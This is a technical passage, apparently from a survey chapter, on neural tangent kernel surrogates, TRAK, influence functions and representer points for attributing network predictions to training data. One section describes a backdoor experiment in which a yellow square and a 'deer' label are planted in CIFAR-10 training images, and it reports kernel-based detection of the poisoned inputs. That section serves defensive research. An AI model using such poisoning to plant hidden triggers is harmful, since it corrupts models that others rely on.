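Engel and colleagues' main measure is Kendall's τ, which compares how the surrogate and the network rank test images by the probability given to each image's correct class. τ is the share of image pairs that the two order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.776 means that they order 88.8% of pairs the same way.

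They also report the difference in test accuracy and a rate of shared misclassification. This rate is the fraction of images that both models assign to the same wrong class, out of all images that at least one model gets wrong.

They preferred τ to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation because any two accurate classifiers have a Pearson correlation near 1, even if nothing else connects them. Their thought experiment has two unrelated classifiers and two equally common classes, with outputs that cluster tightly around 0 and 1. Half of all pairs of images contain one from each class, and the classifiers nearly always order these pairs the same way. They order the other half at random, which gives a τ of about 0.5. So even τ can be well above zero when the classifiers share nothing but their accuracy.

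The 0.5 baseline applies when images are ranked by the probability of a fixed class. If they are ranked by the probability of their correct class, almost all the values are near 1, and the baseline in the thought experiment falls to about zero. But some real images are harder than others for any network, which raises the correlation again. The τ between two networks trained from different seeds would have been a better baseline. Engel and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of their small tasks but do not report this τ.

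### Results for eight networks

The small tasks each use two classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The larger tasks are the full CIFAR-10 and CoLA, in which BERT-base, a pretrained language model, classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| Network and task | Network accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy minus network's (points) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (two classes) | 99.64% | +0.03 | 0.708 |
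| Convolutional, MNIST (two classes) | 98.4% | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 (two classes) | 94.94% | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (two classes) | 97.95% | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | −0.28 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 93.33% | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.91% | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 83.4% | −0.1 | 0.78 |

The accuracy gap between a surrogate and its network was a poor guide to how well their predictions agreed. The surrogate for the fully connected network came within 0.03 points of the network's accuracy but had one of the lowest correlations. The Fashion-MNIST surrogate had the largest accuracy gap and the highest correlation.

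For ResNet18, Engel and colleagues compared several kernels. The embedding kernel sums the inner products of activations over several layers, while the conjugate kernel uses only the last hidden layer. "Projected" kernels use compressed gradients, and the pseudo-NTK approximates the NTK with less computation by using the gradient of the summed logits.

The last column follows from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper. If S is the sum of the two error rates and R is the rate of shared misclassification, the two models predict different classes for at most S(1 − R)/(1 + R) of the images.

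| Kernel | τ | Shared misclassification | Different class chosen (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.75 | 2.0% |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 1.8% |
| Trace NTK without normalisation | 0.658 | 0.65 | 3.1% |
| Conjugate kernel | 0.630 | 0.73 | 2.2% |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 2.4% |

All six surrogates predict the same class as the network for about 97% of the images or more. A retrained copy of the network would probably disagree with it much more often, on about 7% of the images according to the rule of thumb for this accuracy. This is strong evidence that the surrogate reproduces the network's predicted classes.

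The kernels differ much more in how well they reproduce the ranking by confidence. In many of the pairs that τ counts, the network probably gives both images almost the same high probability, so a low τ need not mean that the predicted classes differ much. A low τ does matter if one wants to explain how confident the network is.

Normalisation helped despite its theoretical drawback, perhaps because features in a small range make the surrogate easier to fit. It also helped on BERT-base, where the trace NTK reached 0.81 with normalisation and 0.5 without it. In the same comparison of kernels, the embedding kernel reached 0.65 and the conjugate kernel 0.52. But the conjugate kernel had the highest rate of shared misclassification on BERT-base, 0.91 against 0.67 for the trace NTK, so one measure alone is not enough to judge which kernel is the most faithful.

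### Where the agreement weakens

Engel and colleagues got mixed results when they fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels, though one would expect this to improve the match. For the trace NTK on ResNet18, τ fell from 0.776 to 0.44. They suspect that fitting to the labels works better because the surrogate then solves the same problem as the network did. But the projected pseudo-NTK improved from 0.407 to 0.67, and the conjugate kernel stayed at 0.63. The trace kernel's features include the last-layer activations, which are enough to reproduce the network, so the drop probably comes from the normalisation or the fitting procedure.

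The agreement also depends on the choice of test inputs. In a separate experiment, Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart and fitted SVMs with the trained kernels. They then altered the images slightly, in the direction that worsened each model's predictions most. The SVMs were much more vulnerable to these changes than the networks. A surrogate can therefore agree with a network on ordinary images but respond quite differently to images altered to mislead them.

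### Detecting poisoned data

In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square into a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to "deer". A network trained on this data classified nearly every test image with a yellow square as a deer.

The surrogate based on the trace NTK matched this network less closely than in the earlier experiments. The correlation was 0.643 on clean test images and 0.569 on images with the square. The rates of shared misclassification were 0.44 and 0.12, respectively.

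The same kernel detected the corrupted inputs almost perfectly. For each test image, Engel and colleagues found the five training images with the highest kernel values and flagged the test image if at least three of them had the square. This rule flagged every test image with a square, and 99.99% of the flagged images had one. The unnormalised kernel did nearly as well, although its surrogate had a correlation of only 0.125 on the poisoned images.

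The two results are compatible because detecting poisoned images requires much less of the kernel than ranking them by the network's confidence. Suppose the square adds the same component of length 3 to each poisoned image's gradient vector, at right angles to everything else, and the rest of the vector has length 1. Two images with the square then have a cosine of at least (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, however different the rest of their vectors are. An image with the square and a clean one have a cosine of at most 1/√10 (about 0.32), so the five nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are all poisoned. But to rank the poisoned images, the surrogate must use the small remaining components correctly.

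Detection also does not use the surrogate's fitted weights W, so it does not test whether they are right. It does show that the gradient features respond strongly to the square, which is useful for tracing an attack.

The conjugate kernel failed at this task. Engel and colleagues report a precision of 1.65% and a recall of 50.61%. These figures cannot both be correct if the clean and poisoned test sets are about the same size. Engel and colleagues may have swapped them, but the kernel is useless as a detector either way.

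### Splitting a prediction among training examples

The fitted surrogate provides a decomposition attribution. The contribution of training example i to the logit for class c is

Aᵢ = W_ci κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c/N,

where N is the number of training examples. The second term divides the class constant equally among them, so the contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's logit. A contribution can be negative. For instance, similarity to training images of dogs usually lowers the logit for "cat".

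The contributions add up to the surrogate's output, which can differ from the network's. When Engel and colleagues plotted the network's outputs against the surrogate's, the relationship was usually a straight line or an S-shaped curve. They fitted an invertible curve to convert one into the other and tested it on held-out images. The conversion brings the two sets of predictions closer, but if the curve is not a straight line, the contributions no longer add up to the network's output.

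In the ResNet18 examples that Engel and colleagues inspected, most of the logit came from small contributions by thousands of training images. To illustrate, suppose that 5,000 images of cars contribute an average of 0.002 each to a logit of 10. An image that contributes 0.05, or 25 times the average, would rank near the top but account for only 0.5% of the logit. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing only the highest-scoring images may mislead people about the reasons for a prediction.

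One example is an inflatable boat that the network misclassified as a frog. In the surrogate, training images of cats raised the logit for their own class more than images of any other class raised theirs. But images from other classes lowered the "cat" logit so much that "frog" had the highest logit. A list of the most similar images would not show this, because the result depended on the negative contributions.

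The spread of the contributions depends partly on the kernel. Engel and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cosine normalisation, since typical contributions lie in a much narrower range without it. Dividing the constant b_c equally also spreads the total by construction. The finding is therefore specific to this surrogate, and it conflicts with TRAK's sparse scores.

### Fitted weights and the network's own use of the data

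Even a surrogate that reproduced every prediction could assign the wrong weights to the training examples. Suppose the training set contains two identical images with the same label, and a software error made the network skip the second one throughout training. The surrogate is trained on both, and a ridge penalty would give them equal weights, because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. Half of their joint contribution would then be attributed to an image that was not used to train the network.

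The problem also arises without duplicates. The kernel machines that Vyas and colleagues fitted to fresh images were about as accurate as the network. Their predictions could also be decomposed into contributions from individual images, but none of those images were used to train the network. A good fit to new data is evidence about the kernel's features, but it does not show which training examples produced them.

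The exact formula for homogeneous networks with weight decay gives the right coefficients, but only for the full, unnormalised kernel. A refit with a different penalty and a normalised kernel need not give the same values.

Engel and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the surrogate computes its outputs in the same way as the network. They describe this similarity as an assumption that needs testing for each new pair of network and surrogate, and suggest computing the kernel at several points in training to approximate the path kernel. The high correlations they report support using the surrogate to predict the network's output, but don't validate the individual contributions, since many different sets of contributions can add up to the same output.

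### The cost of the kernel and how to reduce it

For CIFAR-10, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, put the memory that the full kernel matrix needs at more than 1.8 terabytes. They proposed the pseudo-NTK, which adds up the logits before taking the gradient:

K_p(x, x') = (1/C) (Σ_c φ_c(x)) · (Σ_c φ_c(x')).

The resulting matrix has N rows instead of NC, which reduces the memory by a factor of C² and the computation by up to C³, or 100 and 1,000 for ten classes. At random starting weights, the relative error of the approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width. The proof does not cover trained networks. Their full kernels have large entries between different classes, and the approximation sets these entries to zero.

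Mohamadi and colleagues nevertheless found that training brought the two kernels' predictions closer together. They fitted both to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the results on 500 others. The pseudo-NTK was almost always more accurate.

Ordinary training of a classifier may also change what the pseudo-NTK measures. With the cross-entropy loss, the errors on each example add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. Weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. As the sum shrinks, the summed logits depend less on the earlier layers, and the pseudo-NTK approaches the conjugate kernel, apart from a constant. This could explain why Engel and colleagues unexpectedly found that the two kernels often picked the same training images as most similar. The kernels are still not interchangeable in practice, because the projected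 pseudo-NTK detected every poisoned image.

The trace NTK also has just N rows, but it requires a separate gradient for each class. To reduce the remaining computation, Engel and colleagues compressed every gradient to 10,240 numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix. A random projection of this size approximately preserves inner products, typically changing a cosine by about 0.01. *TRAK* uses the same technique.

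| Kernel | ResNet18: time | ResNet18: τ | BERT-base: time | BERT-base: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 389 hours | 0.776 | 1,200 hours | 0.809 |
| Projected trace NTK | 1.12 hours | 0.737 | 22 minutes | 0.800 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 7.4 minutes | 0.407 | 12 minutes | 0.72 |

For ResNet18, projection made the computation about 350 times faster and lowered τ by only 0.04. The true speedup may be smaller, because Engel and colleagues say their implementation of the unprojected kernel was inefficient. They recommend the projected trace NTK when there are few classes. With very many classes, the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only practical option, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of gradients per example.

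The number of training examples is a separate obstacle because the size of the kernel matrix grows with the square of that number. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that the kernel of a ResNet50 on all 1.3 million ImageNet images would require at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and 1.69 × 10¹² stored values. Their method replaces the training images with a much smaller synthetic set, applies a random projection, and then combines the resulting gradients into a few synthetic gradients that cover the main directions of the kernel. Together these steps reduce the computational requirements by a factor of up to about 100,000.

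Mahowald and colleagues fitted their surrogate to the network's outputs because they wanted to reconstruct the network rather than build the most accurate classifier. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a surrogate built from five synthetic gradients reached 76% accuracy. This is impressive compression, but the surrogate's prediction still differed from that of a ResNet-18 on 22% of test images. Using synthetic gradients also removes the link to the data that attribution needs, because the terms of the decomposition no longer correspond to actual training examples.

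## How TRAK turns the after kernel into attribution scores

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, estimates how a prediction would change if a training example were missing. It uses the same gradient features as a fitted kernel surrogate, whose contributions only split up one prediction. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the method in *TRAK*, building on a formula from 1981 that approximates this effect well for logistic regression. Their method turns a trained network into a logistic regression on its gradients, applies the formula, and then averages and trims the resulting scores.

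### From a network to a logistic regression

In this section, an example z is an input together with its correct label. TRAK measures the network's behaviour on z with the output f(z; θ) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. As explained earlier, the cross-entropy loss for any number of classes then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of a single logistic regression.

Park and colleagues advise choosing an output function that makes as much of the model linear as possible while keeping the loss curved. If the loss itself were the output, the linearised loss would be a straight-line function of the weights, with no curvature and so no unique minimum to move to when an example is removed. With log(p/(1 − p)) as the output, the network becomes linear while the logistic loss on top of it keeps its curvature. For models that solve several classification problems at once,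 they add up the outputs, so a language model that fills in hidden words gets one term for each hidden token.

TRAK next replaces the network with its anchored linear model at θ*. In this model, each training example zᵢ has its gradient g(zᵢ) = ∇f(zᵢ; θ*) as input, plus a fixed offset. (Earlier sections wrote φ for this gradient, but TRAK uses φ for a compressed version.) The offsets affect the later formulas only through the predicted probabilities, which come directly from the network.

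TRAK then compresses the gradients. It draws a matrix P of independent standard normal numbers, with one row for each weight and k columns, and computes

φ(z) = Pᵀ g(z).

The inner product φ(z) · φ(z') is approximately k times the after kernel of z and z', and the factor k cancels in the final score. The experiments use values of k from 1,000 to 20,000. For a network with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, storing P would take more than a terabyte, so the software generates the entries of P on demand.

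With full gradients, the regression usually has more weights than training examples, so the matrix that the next step inverts is singular. The projection also addresses this problem, because choosing k smaller than the number of examples generally makes the matrix invertible. Park and colleagues therefore add no regularisation beyond what the projection implies. The projected regression is a simpler model than the full linearisation, and it also takes less compute.

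### The one-step Newton formula

Write φᵢ for the projected gradient of training example i and pᵢ for the probability of its correct class. If the regression has reached its optimum, the pulls of all the examples cancel:

Σ (1 − pᵢ) φᵢ = 0.

Deleting example i removes its pull, which leaves the remaining loss with a gradient of (1 − pᵢ) φᵢ. Newton's method approximates this loss by a quadratic function with the same slope and curvature and moves to its minimum. That takes the weights from θ* to roughly

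θ₋ᵢ = θ* − H₋ᵢ⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where H₋ᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives without example i, and θ now denotes the weights of the projected regression.

It would be expensive to invert a new matrix for every example. Fortunately, deleting one example subtracts only a single term, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ, from the full matrix H, and a standard identity (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives the new inverse from the old one. The estimated effect of example i on the output is then

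f(z; θ*) − f(z; θ₋ᵢ) ≈ (1 − pᵢ) φ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ φᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

with H = ΦᵀRΦ and hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢᵀ H⁻¹ φᵢ.

Φ is the n × k matrix whose rows are the φᵢ. R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the curvature of the logistic loss at each example. The number hᵢ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the example determines its own fitted output. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed. The loss is then flatter in the direction of φᵢ, so the weights move further.

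### The terms that TRAK drops

TRAK replaces R with the identity matrix and omits the denominator. The scores of all n training examples are then

τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

where Q is the n × n diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ. The i-th entry of τ(z) is (1 − pᵢ) φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ, and it is positive if the example raised the output. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives more weight to examples that the network has not fitted well. The inverse matrix discounts directions that many training examples share. If a training set consisted of c copies of one example, for instance, the inverse would divide each copy's score by c.

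The same expression is the limit, as λ goes to zero, of

K(z, X) (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ Q,

where K is the projected after kernel. This is the kernel ridge formula with the network's remaining errors, 1 − pᵢ, in place of the labels, and with each example's term kept separate.

Park and colleagues drop the two terms on purely empirical grounds, writing in the main text that both have little effect. Their ablation on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 supports this only for the denominator. They measured the rank correlation between each variant's summed scores and the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets. Adding the denominator alone left the correlation at 0.499, while adding R alone lowered it to 0.403. Adding both gave 0.430.

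Oddly, including R makes the scores worse even though the derivation requires it, possibly because R gives very little weight to examples that the network classifies confidently. An example with p = 0.6 has an entry of 0.24, while one with p = 0.9999 has an entry of about 0.0001. If the network is nearly certain about most training examples, a few uncertain ones determine ΦᵀRΦ, and its inverse becomes unstable.

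A rank correlation also cannot detect an error that multiplies every score by the same factor. In the full formula, the examples' leverages add up to k. With k = 2,000 and 10,000 training images, as in the ablation, the average leverage is 0.2, so including the missing denominator would raise a typical score by about a quarter. If the leverages are all similar, this hardly changes the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) keeps both terms in its theoretical analysis of the method.

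In a logistic regression with one constant feature, the size of a score can be far from the real effect of deleting a training example. Suppose three training examples belong to class A and one to class B. The fitted probability of A is 3/4, so its logit is log 3. Deleting one class A example and refitting lowers the logit to log 2.

| Calculation | Effect of one class A example on the logit |
|---|---|
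| Retraining without the example | 0.405 |
| One Newton step | 0.444 |
| Newton formula without the denominator | 0.333 |
| TRAK score, without the denominator or R | 0.063 |

The Newton step is slightly off because the curvature of the logistic loss changes as the weights move. Omitting the denominator turns a small overestimate into a larger underestimate. Dropping R then divides the score by more than five, because the curvature at every example is 3/16, not 1. In this regression, the factor is the same for all four examples, so their order does not change. In general, one can compare TRAK scores for the same prediction, but not read them as changes in the logit.

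The denominator matters more for predicting the actual size of an effect. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, text and audio, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and compared predicted with actual changes. Predictions without the denominator were typically too small, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ brought them close to the results of retraining. The gap was largest when there were few examples per weight, and strong regularisation closed it. The models were true logistic regressions, so the comparison shows the effect of the denominator without any error from linearising a network.

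### Influence functions and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The single-model score is also a version of the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to machine-learning models. Instead of deleting an example, an influence function gives it slightly less weight in the training loss. At a minimum, the total gradient must stay at zero, and from this condition one can calculate how quickly the weights move. Scaling that rate up to a full deletion gives the estimate

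−∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and H is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's total training loss. For the logistic loss, −∇ℓᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) g(zᵢ). The estimate then has the same form as the Newton formula without its denominator, but with a different matrix.

By the chain rule, the Hessian has two parts:

H = Σ ℓ''ᵢ g(zᵢ) g(zᵢ)ᵀ + Σ ℓ'ᵢ ∇²f(zᵢ; θ*).

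Here ℓ'ᵢ and ℓ''ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The left sum is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains the curvature of the loss but treats the network's gradients as fixed. The right sum contains the curvature of the network, meaning how its gradients change with the weights, weighted by the remaining errors.

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the right-hand sum. A model that is linear in its weights has ∇²f = 0, so its Hessian is just the left-hand sum. The Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore the exact Hessian of the anchored linear model at θ*. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also notes that the approximation amounts to linearising the network. For the logistic loss, ℓ''ᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so projecting the gradients turns the left-hand sum into ΦᵀRΦ.

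Park and colleagues make this connection for their final score, but the connection is exact only if R is kept. If R is replaced by the identity, the matrix becomes the Gauss-Newton matrix of the squared loss, while the errors in Q still come from the logistic loss.

Unlike the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix that replaces it has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the output. The network's own curvature can make the Hessian indefinite, so that the loss falls in some directions even though its gradient is zero. The network f(x) = awx has such a point at a = w = 0. With one training example at x = 1, target 2 and the squared loss, the Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so one direction would get an influence with the wrong sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix can still be singular, and at this point it is zero, so methods that use it usually add a small multiple of the identity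 before inverting it, which is called damping.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the damped Gauss-Newton influence function is the exact solution to a different problem from leave-one-out retraining. In this problem, one starts from the trained network and reduces the influence of a single example, with penalties for moving the weights and for changing the outputs on the training set. The penalty on the outputs is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds the tangent line at the old one. For the squared loss, it is half the squared change in the output.

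The slope of this penalty is zero at θ*, so its second derivative there has no contribution from the network's curvature and exactly equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The question also makes sense for a network that has not reached a minimum, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that trained networks usually have not. But the question concerns a small adjustment to one existing network, and training a new network without the example may lead to entirely different parameters.

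### Leave-one-out on a model with one weight

The earlier model f(x; w) = w + w²x shows the errors in these approximations separately. Its two training examples are both at x = 0, with targets 1 and 3. Training on both gave w = 2 and f(1) = 6. Training without the target-3 example gives w = 1 and f(1) = 2, so that example's true influence on f(1) is 6 − 2 = 4.

The anchored linear model predicts 6 + 5(w − 2) at x = 1. Trained only on the example with target 1, it also moves to w = 1, where it predicts 1. It therefore estimates the influence as 5.

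For the first-order score, the gradient features are 1 at both training examples and 5 at x = 1. The squared loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1 + 1 = 2. The network's output is 1 below the target of 3, so the score is 5 × ½ × 1 = 2.5. Each example contributes half of H, so its leverage is 1/2. Dividing the score by 1 − 1/2 gives 5, which matches the result of retraining the anchored model.

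| Calculation | Influence of the example with target 3 | Influence of the example with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | 4 | −6 |
| Retraining the anchored linear model | 5 | −5 |
| First-order score | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| First-order score with the leverage denominator | 5 | −5 |

The difference between 2.5 and 5 comes entirely from the denominator. The first-order score omits it and so uses the full curvature of the loss from before the deletion, although half of that curvature came from the deleted example. With the denominator restored, the Newton step exactly matches the retrained anchored model, because the squared loss has constant curvature.

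The difference between 5 and 4 comes from linearising the network. The slope of f(1) with respect to w is 5 at w = 2, but it falls to 3 at w = 1 and averages 4 in between. Deleting the other example moves w up to 3, where the slope is 7, so the linearisation underestimates the effect. The Gauss-Newton matrix is exact here because the output at x = 0 is w. An accurate Hessian therefore does not guarantee an accurate influence estimate for an input where the network's output is nonlinear in its parameters.

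For the example with target 3, the two errors partly cancel, and the first-order score is 1.5 too low. For the example with target 1, the errors add up, and the score is −2.5 instead of −6. Restoring the denominator improves both estimates but cannot remove the linearisation error.

At x = 1, the refitted kernel machine predicts 10, while the network outputs 6. Without the example with target 3, the kernel machine predicts 5, so it also estimates that example's influence as 5. The offset it lacks is the same before and after the deletion and cancels in the difference. A surrogate can therefore have a large error in its predictions and still estimate the effect of a deletion as well as the anchored model does.

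### Averaging over models

The training data cannot explain why networks trained from different random seeds disagree, so TRAK trains M networks, each on a random subset of the training set, often half of it. It averages Q and φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ separately over the networks, then multiplies the two averages. The resulting score describes the training procedure rather than any single network. A network's own score may be more appropriate for explaining why that network made a prediction, even if the averaged score better predicts the results of retraining.

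Training on subsets also changes which counterfactual the method estimates. In the earlier example with two identical training examples, deleting one lowered the prediction by about 0.005 when the other was present and by 0.990 when the other was absent. A random half of a large dataset contains the other copy about half the time, so the average effect is about 0.50. Park and colleagues say they use subsets because data can be duplicated or redundant.

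Their published algorithm captures this only in part. For every network, Φ has a row for each example in the full training set, including those the network did not train on. Both copies of a duplicate therefore stay in ΦᵀΦ and still share the score, and the subsets can change that score only through the networks' gradients and probabilities. The Newton formula strictly applies only to examples on which a network trained, but Park and colleagues found that scoring the others as well gave slightly better results.

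### Soft-thresholding and the dispute over sparsity

The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if its magnitude is smaller than that amount. With a threshold of 0.02, scores of 0.05, 0.01 and −0.03 become 0.03, 0 and −0.01. This removes noise if most of the true scores are close to zero. For ImageNet, Park and colleagues keep the 1,000 largest scores for each test image because each class has about 1,300 training images.

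Park and colleagues take the assumption of sparsity from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained very large numbers of networks on random subsets of the training data and fitted a linear model that predicts the output from which examples are in each subset. Only a few examples had substantial weights for a given prediction. However, some of this sparsity comes from the method, because Ilyas and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. In addition, soft-thresholding helped TRAK only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not on the two binary classification tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that a prediction depends on fewer examples when there are more classes.

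By contrast, Engel and colleagues found that most of a logit came from small contributions by thousands of images. The two findings need not conflict, because Engel and colleagues split up the output of a fixed surrogate, while TRAK estimates the effect of removing examples.

In an example of kernel ridge regression with λ = 1 and two features, a thousand identical examples have features (1, 0), one rare example has features (0, 1), and all the labels are 1. For a test input with features (1, 0.1), the prediction is about 1.049. In the decomposition, the common examples contribute about 0.001 each, which together make up 95% of the total, and the rare example contributes 0.05. Deleting a common example lowers the prediction by only about 0.000001, since 999 others remain. Deleting the rare one lowers it by 0.05, which is 98% of the sum of all the deletion effects.

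Setting the common examples' scores to zero barely changes the estimated effect of removing a random half of the data. Removing 500 of these examples lowers the model's prediction by about 0.001. Removing all 1,000 lowers it by 0.999. One could not predict this larger drop from either the thresholded or the original scores, because a thousand effects of 0.000001 add up to only 0.001. The sparsity assumption is therefore reasonable for scattered deletions, but it does not show that a prediction depends on only a few examples.

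TRAK scores cannot serve as shares of a prediction. At a stationary point without weight decay, the errors satisfy Σ (1 − pᵢ) φᵢ = 0, so a single model's scores sum to zero before averaging and thresholding, whatever the network predicts. In the regression with three examples of class A and one of class B, each class A example scores 0.0625 and the class B example scores −0.1875.

### Representer points

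Representer-point methods belong to the decomposition tradition but use some of the same ingredients. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, write a logit as a weighted sum of inner products between the last-layer activations of the test input and those of the training examples. This is the earlier last-layer formula for networks with weight decay, where each coefficient is proportional to the example's remaining error. If the network does not meet the formula's conditions, the method first retrains the last layer, with a penalty, to approximate the original outputs.

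*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) identifies two problems. First, the explanation describes the modified network, and the top-ranked training images change with the strength of the penalty. Second, the ranking is nearly the same for every test image in a class. For four CIFAR-10 images that the network assigned to the same class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order. This is probably because the coefficients vary far more than the similarities within a class, so the least well-fitted examples rank first for almost any test image.

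Their alternative keeps the original last layer. It takes one small step away from the trained last-layer weights θ_L to a nearby point θ'_L where the loss is higher, and expands the gradient of the loss around that point. Since the gradient at θ_L is close to zero, this gives

θ_L ≈ θ'_L − H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ,

where H is the average Hessian and the gradients are those at θ'_L. Multiplying by the test input's activations a(x) splits the logit into n terms,

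(1/n) θ'_L · a(x) − (1/n) a(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The left-hand part is the same for every training example, so only the right-hand part, a last-layer influence function evaluated at θ'_L, affects the ranking. The method is therefore a hybrid whose terms add up to the prediction, as in a decomposition, but rank the examples by estimated influence.

This can make the sign of a term misleading. For the anchored model in the worked example, with the nearby point very close to w = 2, the same construction splits f(1) = 6 into two base shares of 3. Adding the first-order scores of 2.5 and −2.5 gives 5.5 for the example with target 3 and 0.5 for the example with target 1. The share for the example with target 1 is positive, even though deleting that example would raise f(1) from 6 to 12.

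Sui and colleagues tested their method by flipping the labels of 20% to 30% of the training examples and searching for the flipped labels. It outperformed the original representer method and influence functions by up to 3%. The result is useful for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence about counterfactual scores, because a large remaining error is often enough to identify a mislabelled example.

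*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) places representer points and influence functions in one family, where each score is a weight for the training example multiplied by a kernel between that example and the test input. TRAK's single-model score also has this form, with 1 − pᵢ as the weight and φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ as the kernel. Unlike the representer methods, it uses gradients from every layer, and its inverse matrix lowers the scores of training examples that are redundant with one another.

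## What proofs say about the errors of attribution at the final parameters

TRAK linearises the network at θ*, uses a one-step formula instead of refitting the linear model, and compresses the gradients from d dimensions to k. Tong and colleagues bound the error of each step and show which steps can distort the scores.

### The setting and the size of each error

The theorems cover smooth models with d parameters and n training examples, where d is smaller than n and both are large. Each label is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns under a true parameter vector β. The Hessian of the training loss must be well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by at most a constant factor. Under these assumptions, deleting one example moves the minimum only slightly.

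Tong and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In the related case, the test example is a copy of the training example. In the unrelated case, the test example is independent of the whole training set. The table gives orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | ‖β‖²/n | at most ‖β‖/n |
| Error from linearising | at most ‖β‖²/n | at most ‖β‖/n |
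| Error from the one-step formula | at most ‖β‖²/n^1.5 | at most ‖β‖/n^1.5 |
| Score after projection | at least (k/d) ‖β‖²/n | at most √(k/d) ‖β‖/n |

The assumptions also imply that ‖β‖² is roughly d. Under them, every gradient g has a length of order one, and each of the d eigenvalues of the average of g gᵀ is about 1/‖β‖². These eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the gradients, so d/‖β‖² must be of order one. A related example therefore has an influence of about d/n, and an unrelated one has an influence of at most about √d/n. With 200 parameters and 10,000 examples, these values are 0.02 and 0.0014.

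The one-step formula is nearly exact because deleting one of n examples moves the weights so little that the curvature of the loss hardly changes. In simulations, its error was smaller than the bound. This result applies to the full Newton formula, not to the published TRAK score, which omits two of the formula's terms.

### Why linearisation distorts the sizes

The bound on the linearisation error is as large as the influence itself, however much data there is. An upper bound does not prove that errors this large occur, and the evidence that they do comes from simulations of logistic regression with three classes.

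The logits in those simulations were linear in the weights, so the only nonlinearity came from TRAK's output function f = log(p/(1 − p)), which is a concave function of the logits when there are more than two classes. The exact Hessian contains the term Σ ℓ'ᵢ ∇²f(zᵢ), which linearisation drops. Because ℓ'ᵢ is negative for every example and f is concave, each example adds positive curvature and the contributions cannot cancel. Dropping this term makes the approximate Hessian too small, and its inverse then makes the scores too large.

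The simulation results are consistent with this. For related examples, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the linearised influence were 1.6 and 1.8 times those of the true influence. Most scores were too large by a similar factor, which changes their sizes much more than their order.

In the theorems' formal setting, the output depends on the input but not on the label. The errors ℓ'ᵢ then average to about zero at the true parameters, and the dropped terms should largely cancel as n grows. The bound is probably loose in that case, and the persistent error probably comes more from TRAK's choice of output for several classes.

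### What projection does to related and unrelated examples

Projection shrinks the scores, even though random projections approximately preserve inner products, because the formula contains an inverse matrix. In coordinates where the full matrix H is the identity, the projected score keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in a k-dimensional subspace.

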